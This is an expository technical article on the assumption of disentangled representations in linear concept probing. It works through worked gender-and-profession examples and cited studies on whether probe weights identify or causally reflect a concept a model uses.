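# Disentangled representations as an assumption in concept probing

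## Concept probes and what they are used to claim

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds about its input. On the way to its output, a network turns each input into long lists of numbers. A researcher takes these lists from a trained network, chooses a property of the input that people can label (the tense of a sentence, the gender of the person a text describes, the truth of a statement), and trains a small classifier to predict the property from the numbers. The property is called the concept, and the classifier is called the probe. If the probe predicts well, the researcher draws conclusions about the network. Some of these conclusions depend on the often unstated assumption that the numbers split into a part that carries the concept and a part that carries everything else. A representation that splits this way is usually called "disentangled".

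De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained classifiers to predict a person's profession from a short biography. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 professions, and removed the opening sentence, which names the profession. In their neural classifier, an encoder h turns the remaining text x into a vector z = h(x), and a final linear layer predicts the profession from z. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, illustrate how probes go wrong with the same pair of attributes, profession and gender.

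To probe such a classifier for gender, a researcher freezes the weights of the encoder and runs a set of biographies through it. Each biography yields a vector z, the frozen representation, and has a concept label y, say +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. (De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns and note that two values are a simplification.) A linear probe computes w·z + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates of z plus a constant, and predicts "woman" when the result is positive. The researcher fits w and b on a training set of biographies, then measures the probe's accuracy on others.

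Suppose it is right nine times out of ten. A result like this can support three claims of very different strength:

- **Readability:** gender can be read from z.
- **Weights:** the probe's weights pick out the features of z that belong to gender, and pass over those that belong to profession or anything else.
- **Use:** the profession classifier relies on those gender features when it makes its predictions.

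In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) found that researchers often moved between such claims without defining their terms. One view he reports, that a linear probe's simplicity means it reveals features the original model uses, conflates all three claims.

### Reading the concept from z

A linear probe can read a concept from a representation that is not disentangled. For example, a vector with two coordinates, p for profession and g for gender, can be mixed into (p + g, p − g). Both new coordinates change when either gender or profession changes, but a linear probe can still recover g as half the difference between them. More generally, any invertible linear mixing leaves the best accuracy a linear probe can achieve unchanged.

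A probe can predict gender from z even if z contains no gender features. In the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, 14.6% of the surgeons are women. Suppose an encoder kept only the profession, and the probing set held 100 surgeons, 15 of them women, and 100 nurses, 90 of them women (the nurse figures are invented for illustration). A probe that predicts "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse is right on 175 of 200 biographies, or 87.5%. It relies on a spurious correlation, an association in the data by which other features predict the concept label without being caused by the concept. The association between profession and gender is real in this data, but it is spurious as a way to detect gender, and the probe's accuracy would fall to 50% on a sample with as many women as men in each profession.

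### Picking out the concept's own features

The weights claim assumes disentanglement, meaning that some features of z belong to gender alone and others do not. Kumar and colleagues separate the two by intervention. A feature belongs to the concept if changing the concept, and the input along with it, changes the feature. The features that pass this test form the concept block, z_p, and the rest form the nuisance block, z_m. A probe is clean if its output stays the same when only nuisance features change. In the mixed vector above, neither coordinate belongs to gender alone, so no choice of coordinates could make the claim true. A researcher could still claim that a direction in the space belongs to gender, but that is a looser version of the assumption, and the researcher should state it explicitly.

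"Changing the concept" can also mean more than one thing. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish what the classifier would predict if a biography used the other gender's pronouns from what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. The two differ because biographies contain other cues to gender. After deleting first names and pronouns, they trained new classifiers to predict gender from the biographies, on a sample balanced by gender within each occupation. These still reached 65.5% accuracy with word lists and 68.2% with a neural network, against 50% for guessing. Words such as "husband" and "women" were among the strongest remaining cues. A feature of z that responds to "husband" counts as nuisance if the intervention swaps only pronouns, but probably as part of the concept block if the intervention changes the person's gender and everything in the biography that follows from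 it.

Even when z separates cleanly into concept and nuisance features, a probe may not rely on the concept features alone, because training rewards correct predictions regardless of which features produce them. Kumar and colleagues prove the stronger result that a probe can put weight on nuisance features even when the concept features alone would give perfect accuracy. Explaining this result requires knowing which boundary a linear probe learns when several would classify the data correctly.

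Labelled vectors are linearly separable if some w and b satisfy y(w·z + b) > 0 for every example. In two dimensions, this means a straight line can put all the women on one side and all the men on the other. In high dimensions, separability is a weak property. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that when the vectors have far more coordinates than there are training examples, the training set is separable with high probability. Fitting the labels exactly means solving one equation per example, with one unknown per coordinate, and when there are more unknowns than equations, an exact solution usually exists, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Perfect training accuracy is therefore poor evidence for claims about the representation, including the claim that a concept is readable from it.

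If one boundary separates the data, there are usually infinitely many that do. The max-margin classifier uses the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training points. With the constant b left out, it is the shortest w for which y(w·z) ≥ 1 on every example. The examples where y(w·z) = 1 are called margin points, or support vectors. The classifier's w is a weighted sum of their vectors, and deleting any other biography would not move the boundary. A correlation between profession and gender among a few borderline biographies can therefore affect the weights even if it is weak in the data as a whole.

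People usually train probes with logistic regression rather than an explicit max-margin objective. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that, on separable data, gradient descent on the logistic loss still converges to the max-margin direction. The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector w. As w grows, the points nearest the boundary contribute almost all of the remaining loss and so determine the direction of w. Convergence is very slow, with the distance to the max-margin direction typically shrinking in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. A fixed penalty on large weights or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam can lead to a different direction. A probe trained for a few passes over the data with some regularisation is therefore only roughly a max-margin classifier.

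### Whether the model uses the features

Belinkov argues that probes are weak evidence that a model uses a concept because the model and the probe are trained in separate steps, and the second step doesn't involve the model's own task. For example, a gender probe is trained without the layer that predicts profession, and that layer might give no weight to the direction the probe reads.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. A probe for tense on one of these encoders still reached 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same architecture trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started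 with. In a further comparison, starting with random vectors lowered that architecture's score from 82.5% to 61.4%. These results show that a probe can detect a property the task did not require. They don't show whether changing the tense information inside the encoder would change its output, because the output can depend on information the task does not require.

Testing whether a model uses a property requires intervening on its representations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from the representations of BERT, a language model, and measured the damage to its word predictions. How well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt those predictions. Probes do sometimes find features that the model uses. Belinkov cites an earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe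 for grammatical number to adjust a language model's internal states and found that the model then did better on examples designed to test number agreement.

Newer experiments show that a probe can read a property accurately along a direction that has little effect on the model's output. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear regression probes for the birth year of named people to Llama-2-7B, an open language model. They then took a person born in, say, the 1920s, replaced the part of the vector along the probe's direction with the value from someone born in the 1980s, and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. It did not change to match when they used the unregularised probe. The squared error against the new decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while a direction trained directly on intervention outcomes reduced it to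 6.4. Yet the unregularised probe had the lowest error at reading the birth year, at least on the 8,000 prompts used to fit it (there was no held-out set).

The explanation lies in directions where the data barely vary, rather than in nuisance features in the ordinary sense. Along each principal direction of the data, the regression weight is the covariance with the target divided by the variance, so a slight accidental covariance can produce a huge weight when the variance is tiny. A penalty on large weights cut the error to 7.1 at the strength that worked best under intervention.

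Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a narrower gap in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a study of a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive, where chance would give fewer than one. Removing the shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had an effect.

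Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what a probe could decode and what a model used. They studied a vision transformer trained to count simple shapes. In its final layers, a probe could read the count from the image patches containing the shapes with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' vectors with vectors from another image no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate on the same patches, but the replacement did change the answer. This is one small model on synthetic images, but it is enough to show that low linear probe accuracy does not rule out that a model uses the information.

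The use claim therefore needs an intervention that changes the concept's features and nothing else. Deleting a probe's direction from z assumes disentanglement. If a gender probe partly relies on profession features, the deletion also removes some of the profession information, the classifier gets worse, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it had relied on gender. Kumar and colleagues produced this error in classifiers they had trained not to use the concept. Editing the text avoids the problem. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the pronouns and titles in the biographies they studied, the neural classifier changed its predicted occupation in 4.6% of cases, and a simpler classifier built on averaged word vectors did so in 12.2%. This test gives good evidence of use without a probe, but it does not locate the gender features in z. *Understanding AI from the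 Inside*, a review of research into the inner mechanisms of networks, excludes probing without any causal test from its definition of the field.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that probes give a more complete account of the mechanism when researchers back them up with interventions.

### Where the word comes from

The term "disentangled" predates concept probing. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, set the goal that a representation should "disentangle the factors of variation" behind the data. It contrasted disentangling, which keeps the factors and separates them, with invariance, which discards whatever the task at hand does not need. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of face photographs, where identity and expression are tangled together in the pixels and a good representation would separate them so that either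 could be used in a later task. Higgins, Amos and colleagues proposed what they called the first formal definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), based on transformations that change some properties of the world and leave the others alone, but *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) still reports no consensus on a definition. The probing literature uses the term for a more modest property, a split of the representation into two parts, and applies it to encoders that were not necessarily trained to have such a split.

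### A favourable case and a belief

Kumar and colleagues assume that z has the form [z_m, z_p] to give the probe what they call the "most favorable" setting, and they conclude that the probe can go wrong even there. For this argument, it hardly matters whether any real encoder is disentangled, provided that entanglement would not make probing easier. That condition is plausible, but the proof does not cover it. They support it with experiments on real text, using encoders on which they did not impose this structure.

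A researcher might probe a profession classifier for gender, remove the probe's direction from the representation z, and claim that the classifier no longer uses gender information and is otherwise unharmed. This claim depends on the encoder representing gender separately from profession, which only evidence about that encoder can establish. The proof by Kumar and colleagues doesn't provide such evidence, because they assumed the separation, and they say that current models might not satisfy their assumptions.

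## Stating the assumption: a concept block and a nuisance block

Kumar and colleagues apply the intervention test from the previous section to one coordinate of z at a time. Their Definition 2.1 calls a coordinate "concept-causal" if it responds when the concept, and the input with it, changes. Their Assumption 3.1 then gives z the form

z = [z_p, z_m],

where the concept block z_p is a vector of d_p numbers containing the concept-causal features, and z_m is a vector of d_m numbers containing the features of the main task, such as predicting a profession. They write the blocks in the opposite order, [z_m, z_p], which makes no mathematical difference.

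In the two-coordinate vector (p, g), where p is profession and g is gender, z_p is g and z_m is p. Rewriting a male nurse's biography to describe a woman changes g from −1 to +1 and leaves p unchanged.

Definition 2.1 doesn't specify whether a coordinate has to respond on every input or only on some. A coordinate might respond to gender in biographies of nurses and stay at zero in biographies of surgeons. It seems safest to count a coordinate as responding if it responds on any input, because a nuisance block is only useful if a researcher can rely on it not to change with the concept. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define this condition precisely in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let X(c) be the input as it would have been if the concept had taken the value c, with all else fixed. A function f is counterfactually invariant to the concept if f(X(c)) = f(X(c′))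 for all values c and c′, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. They wrote the condition for a predictor that should ignore some attribute, but it applies equally well to a single coordinate of z. On this reading, z_m consists of the coordinates that are counterfactually invariant to the concept.

### What the assumption requires

Definition 2.1 alone can divide the coordinates of any vector into two blocks, one possibly empty, because each coordinate either responds to the concept or does not. Assumption 3.1 restricts the representation only because it also places the main-task features in z_m, among the coordinates that do not change when the concept changes.

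In the vector (p, p + g), where p is profession and g is gender, changing gender moves only the second coordinate, so the definition puts the first coordinate in the nuisance block and the second in the concept block. But the second coordinate also depends on profession. A probe that puts weight only on the concept block reads p + g, so its output changes when a nurse's biography becomes a surgeon's. To read gender alone, a probe has to subtract the first coordinate from the second, which puts weight on the nuisance block. A researcher who wants a clean probe presumably wants it to use only the concept block and respond only to the concept, but here it cannot do both.

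Each coordinate therefore has to belong to only one block, responding either to the concept or to other properties of the input, but never to both. Kumar and colleagues come close to this in their appendix, where z_m holds features causally derived from the main-task label and z_p holds features causally derived from the concept label. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018) explicitly state the missing requirement that a feature representing one factor should not change when someone intervenes on another. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) keeps this criterion for correlated factors.

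Some properties of real text don't fit in either block. Veitch and colleagues consider a model that predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, where the sentiment of the review is supposed to be irrelevant. A very enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, which readers might therefore find more helpful. Length then depends on sentiment and affects helpfulness. A coordinate of z that tracks length would be both concept-causal under Definition 2.1 and a main-task feature. Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts, one of which is for properties like this.

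Other coordinates may respond to neither label, such as one that tracks whether a biography uses formal language. Kumar and colleagues treat everything outside the concept block as main-task features, for simplicity, they say. "Nuisance block" is a safer name for the remainder because it doesn't imply a purpose. The simplification matters for predictions that assume z contains only concept and main-task features. For example, Kumar and colleagues prove that a method which repeatedly deletes the directions found by probes can eventually shrink z to zero. On real text, z shrank but did not vanish. They suggest this is because the encoder also holds features uncorrelated with the concept, which the method would not delete.

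The assumption also concerns one encoder with fixed weights. Further training can make a coordinate respond to gender when it previously did not, so evidence about the blocks no longer applies once the weights change. Kumar and colleagues list the frozen encoder among the limitations of their theory.

### What the assumption does not require

The concept block can have any number of coordinates. Suter and colleagues give the example of an object's angle, which an encoder might represent by its cosine and sine. Turning the object changes both numbers. Neither determines the angle alone, but together they do, so the pair can serve as the concept block.

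Nor does the block have to predict the concept label without error. Kumar and colleagues state that condition separately, as Assumption 3.2: the training data are linearly separable using the concept block alone, so that some weight vector ε_p and constant b_p satisfy

y_p(ε_p·z_p + b_p) > 0

for every training example, where y_p is the concept label. A representation can satisfy Assumption 3.1 and fail this one. Suppose g counts the feminine words in a biography and subtracts the masculine ones. Changing the person's gender changes g, so g is concept-causal. But a woman's biography that dwells on her husband and sons may contain more masculine words than feminine ones, and then g has the wrong sign.

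The main-task classifier need not use the concept block either, since its final layer can give those features no weight.

The two blocks do not have to be statistically independent. Kumar and colleagues note that their main result drops an earlier theorem's assumption that the blocks are independent once the label is known. This is easy to miss because much of the work on disentangled representations does pursue independence. For example, Suter and colleagues describe several training methods for image models that push the coordinates of z towards statistical independence.

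### Correlated but causally separate

Take 1,000 invented biographies of nurses and surgeons:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 400 | 100 |
| Surgeons | 100 | 400 |

Let the main-task label y_m be +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon, and let the concept label y_p be +1 for a woman and −1 for a man. The two labels agree for the 400 female nurses and the 400 male surgeons. Kumar and colleagues call the share of examples on which the labels agree the predictive correlation:

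κ = Pr(y_m·y_p > 0).

Here κ = 800/1,000 = 0.8.

Suppose the encoder is ideal, with z_m equal to y_m and z_p equal to y_p. A rule that ignores z_p and answers "woman" whenever z_m is positive is right on 800 biographies, or 80%. If we then change the gender in every biography but not the profession, the concept block z_p flips in all 1,000 cases while the nuisance block z_m stays the same. The rule gives the same answers as before, so it is now right on only 200. The two blocks are perfectly separated under Definition 2.1, even though their correlation coefficient in the original data is 0.6.

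Suter and colleagues express the same distinction in the notation of causal models, where do(A) means that someone sets A by intervention rather than observing it. In the table, the probability of "woman" given "nurse" is 0.8. If someone rewrote every biography to describe a nurse and changed nothing else, half the people would still be women, so the probability of "woman" given do(nurse) is 0.5. Suter and colleagues call a data-generating process disentangled when the factors behind the data do not cause one another, though the factors may share a common cause. Their example is a set of 3D-printed objects made by printers that can print certain shapes only in certain colours. Shape and colour are therefore correlated, but repainting an object does not change its shape.

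Gender and profession are a harder case than shape and colour, because gender plausibly affects which profession a person enters. An intervention that changed gender and allowed it to affect profession would make some nurses surgeons instead, so the nuisance block would change even in the ideal encoder. For the example to work, the intervention has to change gender while holding profession fixed, a condition that is not explicit in Definition 2.1.

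Statistical independence does not establish causal separation either. Let s be +1 for a formal biography and −1 for an informal one, with both styles equally common among women and men, and suppose one coordinate of z equals y_p·s. This coordinate is +1 for half the women and half the men, so on its own it carries no information about gender. But changing the gender in a biography while keeping its style flips the coordinate's sign. The coordinate therefore belongs to the concept block, although testing its correlation with gender would not reveal this.

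κ depends only on the labels, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing which features of z belong to which block. For the same reason, it is only a rough guide to what the nuisance block can predict. In the example, κ matches the 80% accuracy because z_m encodes the profession perfectly and encodes nothing else related to gender. If z_m encoded the wrong profession in a random 10% of cases, the rule's accuracy would fall to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If z_m held other features correlated with gender, a probe could score above 80%. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data with only one value of the concept, so the concept could not help with classification, and then probed the classifiers' representations for it. The probes scored about 50% when κ was 0.5, and their accuracy rose with κ.

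By convention κ runs from 0.5 to 1, because if two labels agree on only 30% of examples, swapping the names of one label's values makes them agree on 70%. Kumar and colleagues read 0.5 as no correlation, which is right if at least one of the labels splits the data evenly but can mislead otherwise. If 90% of the people are surgeons and 90% are men, with no association between the two, the labels still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the biographies, so κ is 0.82 solely because of the imbalance.

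### Rotating the coordinates

Definition 2.1 sorts coordinates, and so its verdict depends on the choice of axes. Take the disentangled vector (p, g) and rotate it by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

u = (p − g)/√2 and v = (p + g)/√2.

For a nurse (p = 1), changing g from −1 to +1 moves u from √2 to 0 and v from 0 to √2. Both coordinates now change with gender, so both belong to the concept block under Definition 2.1. The nuisance block is empty, and no coordinate represents profession alone.

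Like the mixing of p and g in the previous section, the rotation destroys no information. It also preserves every length and distance, so a max-margin probe fitted to the rotated vectors has the same margin and makes the same predictions, with its weight vector rotated by the same 45 degrees. The profession classifier's final layer could be rotated to match, which would leave the classifier's outputs unchanged. So neither the probe's accuracy nor the classifier's behaviour can show whether z satisfies Assumption 3.1.

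A much smaller rotation also breaks the assumption. If the angle is 1 degree, changing gender moves the former profession coordinate by 2 sin 1°, or about 0.035, and moves the gender coordinate by almost 2. For most purposes this representation is as good as disentangled, but the definition allows no movement at all in the profession coordinate. Suter and colleagues replace this yes-or-no test with a measure of how far a group of features shifts, on average, when someone changes the factors it should ignore and holds fixed the factor it should represent.

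Synthetic-Text, one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues built, has this problem at the input to its network. The main task is to detect number words, and the concept is sentence length. Each sentence has ten words, and they lengthen it by adding the word "pad" ten times. They encode a sentence by adding up the GloVe vectors of its words, which are ready-made lists of 100 numbers, one list per word. Lengthening a sentence therefore always adds the same vector, ten times the vector for "pad". GloVe vectors hardly ever contain an exact zero, so probably all 100 coordinates change and the nuisance block is empty, even though the whole change is along a single direction. The later layers of the network may change this, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the dataset satisfies Assumption 3.1. Looser versions of the assumption, which divide z into directions or subspaces instead of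 coordinates, still hold after a rotation.

### Concepts with no clear change of input

Kumar and colleagues could apply Definition 2.1 directly to only one of their four datasets, Synthetic-Text, and even there they used the edits to measure changes in the classifier's output, not to sort coordinates into blocks. They acknowledge that for most sensitive or spurious concepts nobody knows the correct change to make to the input. In their dataset of tweets, for example, the concept is the author's gender, which annotators judged from names and photographs on LinkedIn. Many tweets might read the same if a person of another gender had written them, and for the rest we can only guess which words would differ.

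Sometimes the edit is easy to make but changes more than the concept. In another dataset, the main task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept is the presence of words such as "nobody" or "never". Inserting "never" into a sentence usually changes what it contradicts, so a feature that tracks contradiction would change and count as concept-causal. Replacing "nobody stayed" with "everyone left" also changes the concept but keeps the meaning, so that feature might not change. Whether the feature belongs in the concept block or the nuisance block therefore depends on which edit the researcher has in mind.

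In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity by generating the text themselves. Their causal model specifies which concepts influence which others, and a language model turns the resulting values into a text, such as a CV. To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept's value, update whatever it influences, hold all the random inputs fixed and regenerate the text with the language model. They then compare a classifier's predictions on the two texts. Comparing a coordinate of z instead would give a fully specified version of Definition 2.1, in which the coordinate is concept-causal if h_j(x′) − h_j(x) is not zero for some pair of texts, where h_j(x) is the jth coordinate of z for text x, and x′ is the counterfactual of x. The causal model, which anyone can inspect, then determines whether a change of gender also changes the work experience in a CV. The drawback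 is that the answer holds for synthetic text and for that causal model. For ordinary text, researchers have had to use edits written by people, which Toker and colleagues regard as an imperfect proxy.

Even a simple edit to a text can change more than the concept it targets. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model they tested changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence of each question, the rate was 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable result. They argue that a value such as "female" can enter a text in many ways, and that a model may be reacting to the wording rather than to the value. They measured answers rather than hidden features, where the problem is probably worse. A gender swap, like a paraphrase, is likely to move nearly every coordinate of a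 modern text encoder at least slightly. If it does, Definition 2.1 would again put nearly all of them in the concept block.

Their remedy should carry over to features. They compare the effect of the gender swap with the effect of paraphrases that change a similar share of the text, and check whether the swap's effect has a consistent direction. This approach found a clear gender bias in the professional biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues, which shows that it can detect a real effect. Applied to z, it would assign to the concept block only coordinates that a gender swap moves further than a paraphrase does, or consistently in one direction. This criterion is sensible, but it is statistical and graded, so it does not guarantee the strict invariance of z_m that Assumption 3.1 requires.

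*What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) raises a more basic objection about gender. It argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, a researcher cannot change a person's sex and hold everything else fixed, because some of what is held fixed is part of sex itself. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about social categories in general, finding that in most cases they may not admit a suitable intervention. A researcher can still swap pronouns and titles, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did, but should then describe the concept block as the features that respond to pronouns and titles.

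When no edit is available, researchers can use a weaker check. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the main-task label and the concept both influence the text and neither causes the other, any counterfactually invariant function of the text is statistically independent of the concept among examples with the same main-task label. In the table of nurses and surgeons, z_m predicts gender with 80% accuracy overall, but it doesn't help predict gender among nurses alone because it has the same value for all of them. A researcher could run this test on the tweets using only the labels. If a coordinate still predicts the author's gender among tweets with the same main-task label, it does not belong in the nuisance block, provided the causal assumptions are right. A coordinate that passes may still respond to the concept, as y_p·s does in the example with formal and informal biographies. Because nobody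 observes the same tweet written by a different author, Veitch and colleagues conclude that ordinary data cannot show whether a coordinate that passes is counterfactually invariant.

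## Choosing how strict the separation must be

Assumption 3.1 no longer holds if the axes are rotated, but a researcher who doesn't need the coordinates to be separate can assume something weaker. In the four versions of the assumption, from strictest to loosest, the concept and the nuisance occupy separate coordinates, orthogonal subspaces, subspaces at any angle to each other, or parts of z that only a nonlinear function can separate. Each version implies the looser ones. A looser version is more likely to hold for a real encoder, but it supports weaker claims about what a probe's weights mean.

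### Separate coordinates and orthogonal subspaces

The strictest version, which Kumar and colleagues use, splits the representation into a block of concept coordinates and a block of all the others, z = [z_p, z_m], so no coordinate responds to both the concept and something else. Reordering the coordinates preserves this separation, as does any invertible map within one block, such as replacing two concept coordinates with their sum and difference. A map that mixes the blocks breaks it. The clean probe has the form w_p·z_p, with zero weight on every coordinate of z_m, so a researcher who knows which coordinates belong to each block can check a probe by looking at its weights.

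The second version replaces blocks of coordinates with subspaces, which are lines, planes or their higher-dimensional analogues through the origin. Changing the concept moves z only along directions in a subspace S_p, and changing anything else moves z only along directions in a subspace S_m, which is at right angles to S_p.

Orthogonality alone does not constrain the encoder, because every subspace has an orthogonal complement. For example, *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) defines a concept by a set of linear equations, Az = b, and splits the space into the directions that leave Az unchanged and their orthogonal complement. This split exists for any matrix A, so it constrains the encoder only if we also assume that changing the concept moves z within the complement.

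Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve the orthogonal version because they preserve angles, but stretching one coordinate more than another usually does not. If the concept moves z along (1, 1) and the nuisance moves it along (1, −1), doubling the first coordinate turns these directions into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are no longer perpendicular. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common step before fitting a probe, is a stretch of this kind.

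In the orthogonal version, a probe is clean if its weight vector w lies in S_p. Such a probe can have non-zero weight on every coordinate. For example, the clean gender probe for the vector rotated by 45 degrees in the previous section has weights of equal size and opposite sign on the two coordinates.

### Subspaces that are not orthogonal

The third version no longer requires S_p and S_m to be orthogonal. They only have to be complementary, meaning that every vector is the sum of one vector from S_p and one from S_m in exactly one way. Any invertible linear map preserves this property, and so does adding a constant to every vector.

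Suppose z = (z_p, z_m) is disentangled in the strictest sense, with one coordinate for gender and one for profession, and a linear map turns it into

z' = (z_p + 2z_m, z_m).

Changing gender now moves the vector along (1, 0), and changing profession moves it along (2, 1). The dot product of these directions is 2, so they are not perpendicular. The table compares two probes on z', with +1 for a woman or a nurse and −1 for a man or a surgeon.

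| Biography | z_p | z_m | z' | Output with weights (1, 0) | Output with weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Male nurse | −1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | −3 | −1 |

The probe with weights (1, 0) ignores the second coordinate, which encodes only profession, but the sign of its output still follows profession in every row. The probe with weights (1, −2) needs its weight on the second coordinate to cancel the profession information mixed into the first. Its output is (z_p + 2z_m) − 2z_m = z_p. Its dot product with the nuisance direction (2, 1) is 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, so changing profession does not change its output.

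The general test for a clean probe is that w·v = 0 for every direction v in S_m. Checking for zero weight on the nuisance coordinates is equivalent only when the nuisance directions are the coordinate axes of z_m, as they are in the strictest version. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can have non-zero weights on z_m, and under their assumption such a probe is not clean. But on an encoder that satisfies only the third version, a probe may need non-zero weights on z_m to be clean.

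Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain scans. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes a voxel (one small volume in the scan) that contains no information about the stimulus but shares noise with voxels that do. A linear classifier can give this voxel a large weight to cancel the noise. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) makes the general point that the best weight vector is orthogonal to the distracting signal, so that signal largely determines the weight vector's direction. If the first coordinate of z' were z_p + 5z_m, the clean probe would have weights (1, −5), but changing gender would still move the vector along (1, 0).

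The clean probe's weight vector also gets longer as the mixing gets stronger, and many training methods penalise long weight vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, under a penalty on squared length, the fitted probe follows a rotation of the data but not a general linear map. A regularised probe fitted to z' may therefore make different predictions from one fitted to z, even though the two vectors hold the same information.

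### Reading a concept and changing it

In the original z, the direction for reading gender and the direction for changing it were both (1, 0). In z', the direction for reading it is (1, −2) and the direction for changing it is still (1, 0), so the two are about 63 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues explain why a linear map separates them. If the map multiplies every vector by a matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av, but a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A applied to w) to give the same outputs as before. Displacements and probes change in the same way only if A is a rotation or reflection. When the concept and nuisance subspaces are orthogonal and the concept subspace is a single line, the two directions differ at most in length.

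Researchers often use a probe's weights as if they were the changing direction. Yao and colleagues cite work that steers a model by adding probe weights to its activations, alongside vectors estimated as displacements. In z', adding the gender probe's weights would also change profession. Adding 0.4 × (1, −2) to the vector of a male nurse gives (1.4, 0.2), which moves gender from −1 to +1 as intended but lowers the profession value from 1 to 0.2. Moving along the changing direction instead, by adding 2 × (1, 0), gives (3, 1), the vector of a female nurse.

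Deletion has the same problem. If a researcher removes the component along the reading direction (1, −2), the female nurse becomes (2.8, 1.4) and the male nurse becomes (1.2, 0.6), so another linear probe can still tell them apart. Removing the component along (1, 0) sends both to (0, 1). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the direction that reads a concept a "filter" and the direction along which the model writes it a "pattern". Removing the filter disables only one detector, so a researcher who wants to remove the linear information has to remove the pattern.

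A common estimate of the pattern is the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. In a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each profession, this difference is (2, 0) for z', which points along the changing direction. In the 1,000 biographies of the previous section, where most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, the difference is (4.4, 1.2), or 2 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (2, 1), where the second term comes from profession. A class-mean difference therefore gives the changing direction only if the nuisance does not correlate with the concept in the sample.

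On real models, a probe's filter (its weights) and its pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes on two language models. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The pattern and the class-mean difference were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also varied more when the probe was trained on different parts of the data. These results show that a probe's weights are a poor stand-in for the difference between the classes. Because they are correlational, they don't show that intervening on the concept would move the vectors along that difference.

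A reading direction can be unstable because the representation stores a concept redundantly. Suppose z = (g, g, p), where g is gender and p is profession. The weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (½, ½, 0) all read gender perfectly and ignore profession, so there is no single reading direction. The changing direction is unique, because changing gender alone always moves z along (1, 1, 0). Deleting the direction (1, 0, 0) leaves the second copy of gender intact.

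Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found a similar pattern in BERT's vectors for biographies from the dataset of De-Arteaga and colleagues. They estimated a gender subspace with logistic regression and another with LEACE, a method for erasing concepts. Gender was as readable inside either subspace as in the full vector. It was still readable outside the logistic regression subspace but almost unreadable outside the LEACE subspace. They conclude that a concept may not have a unique subspace, which weakens any claim about a concept's geometry that rests on a single estimation method.

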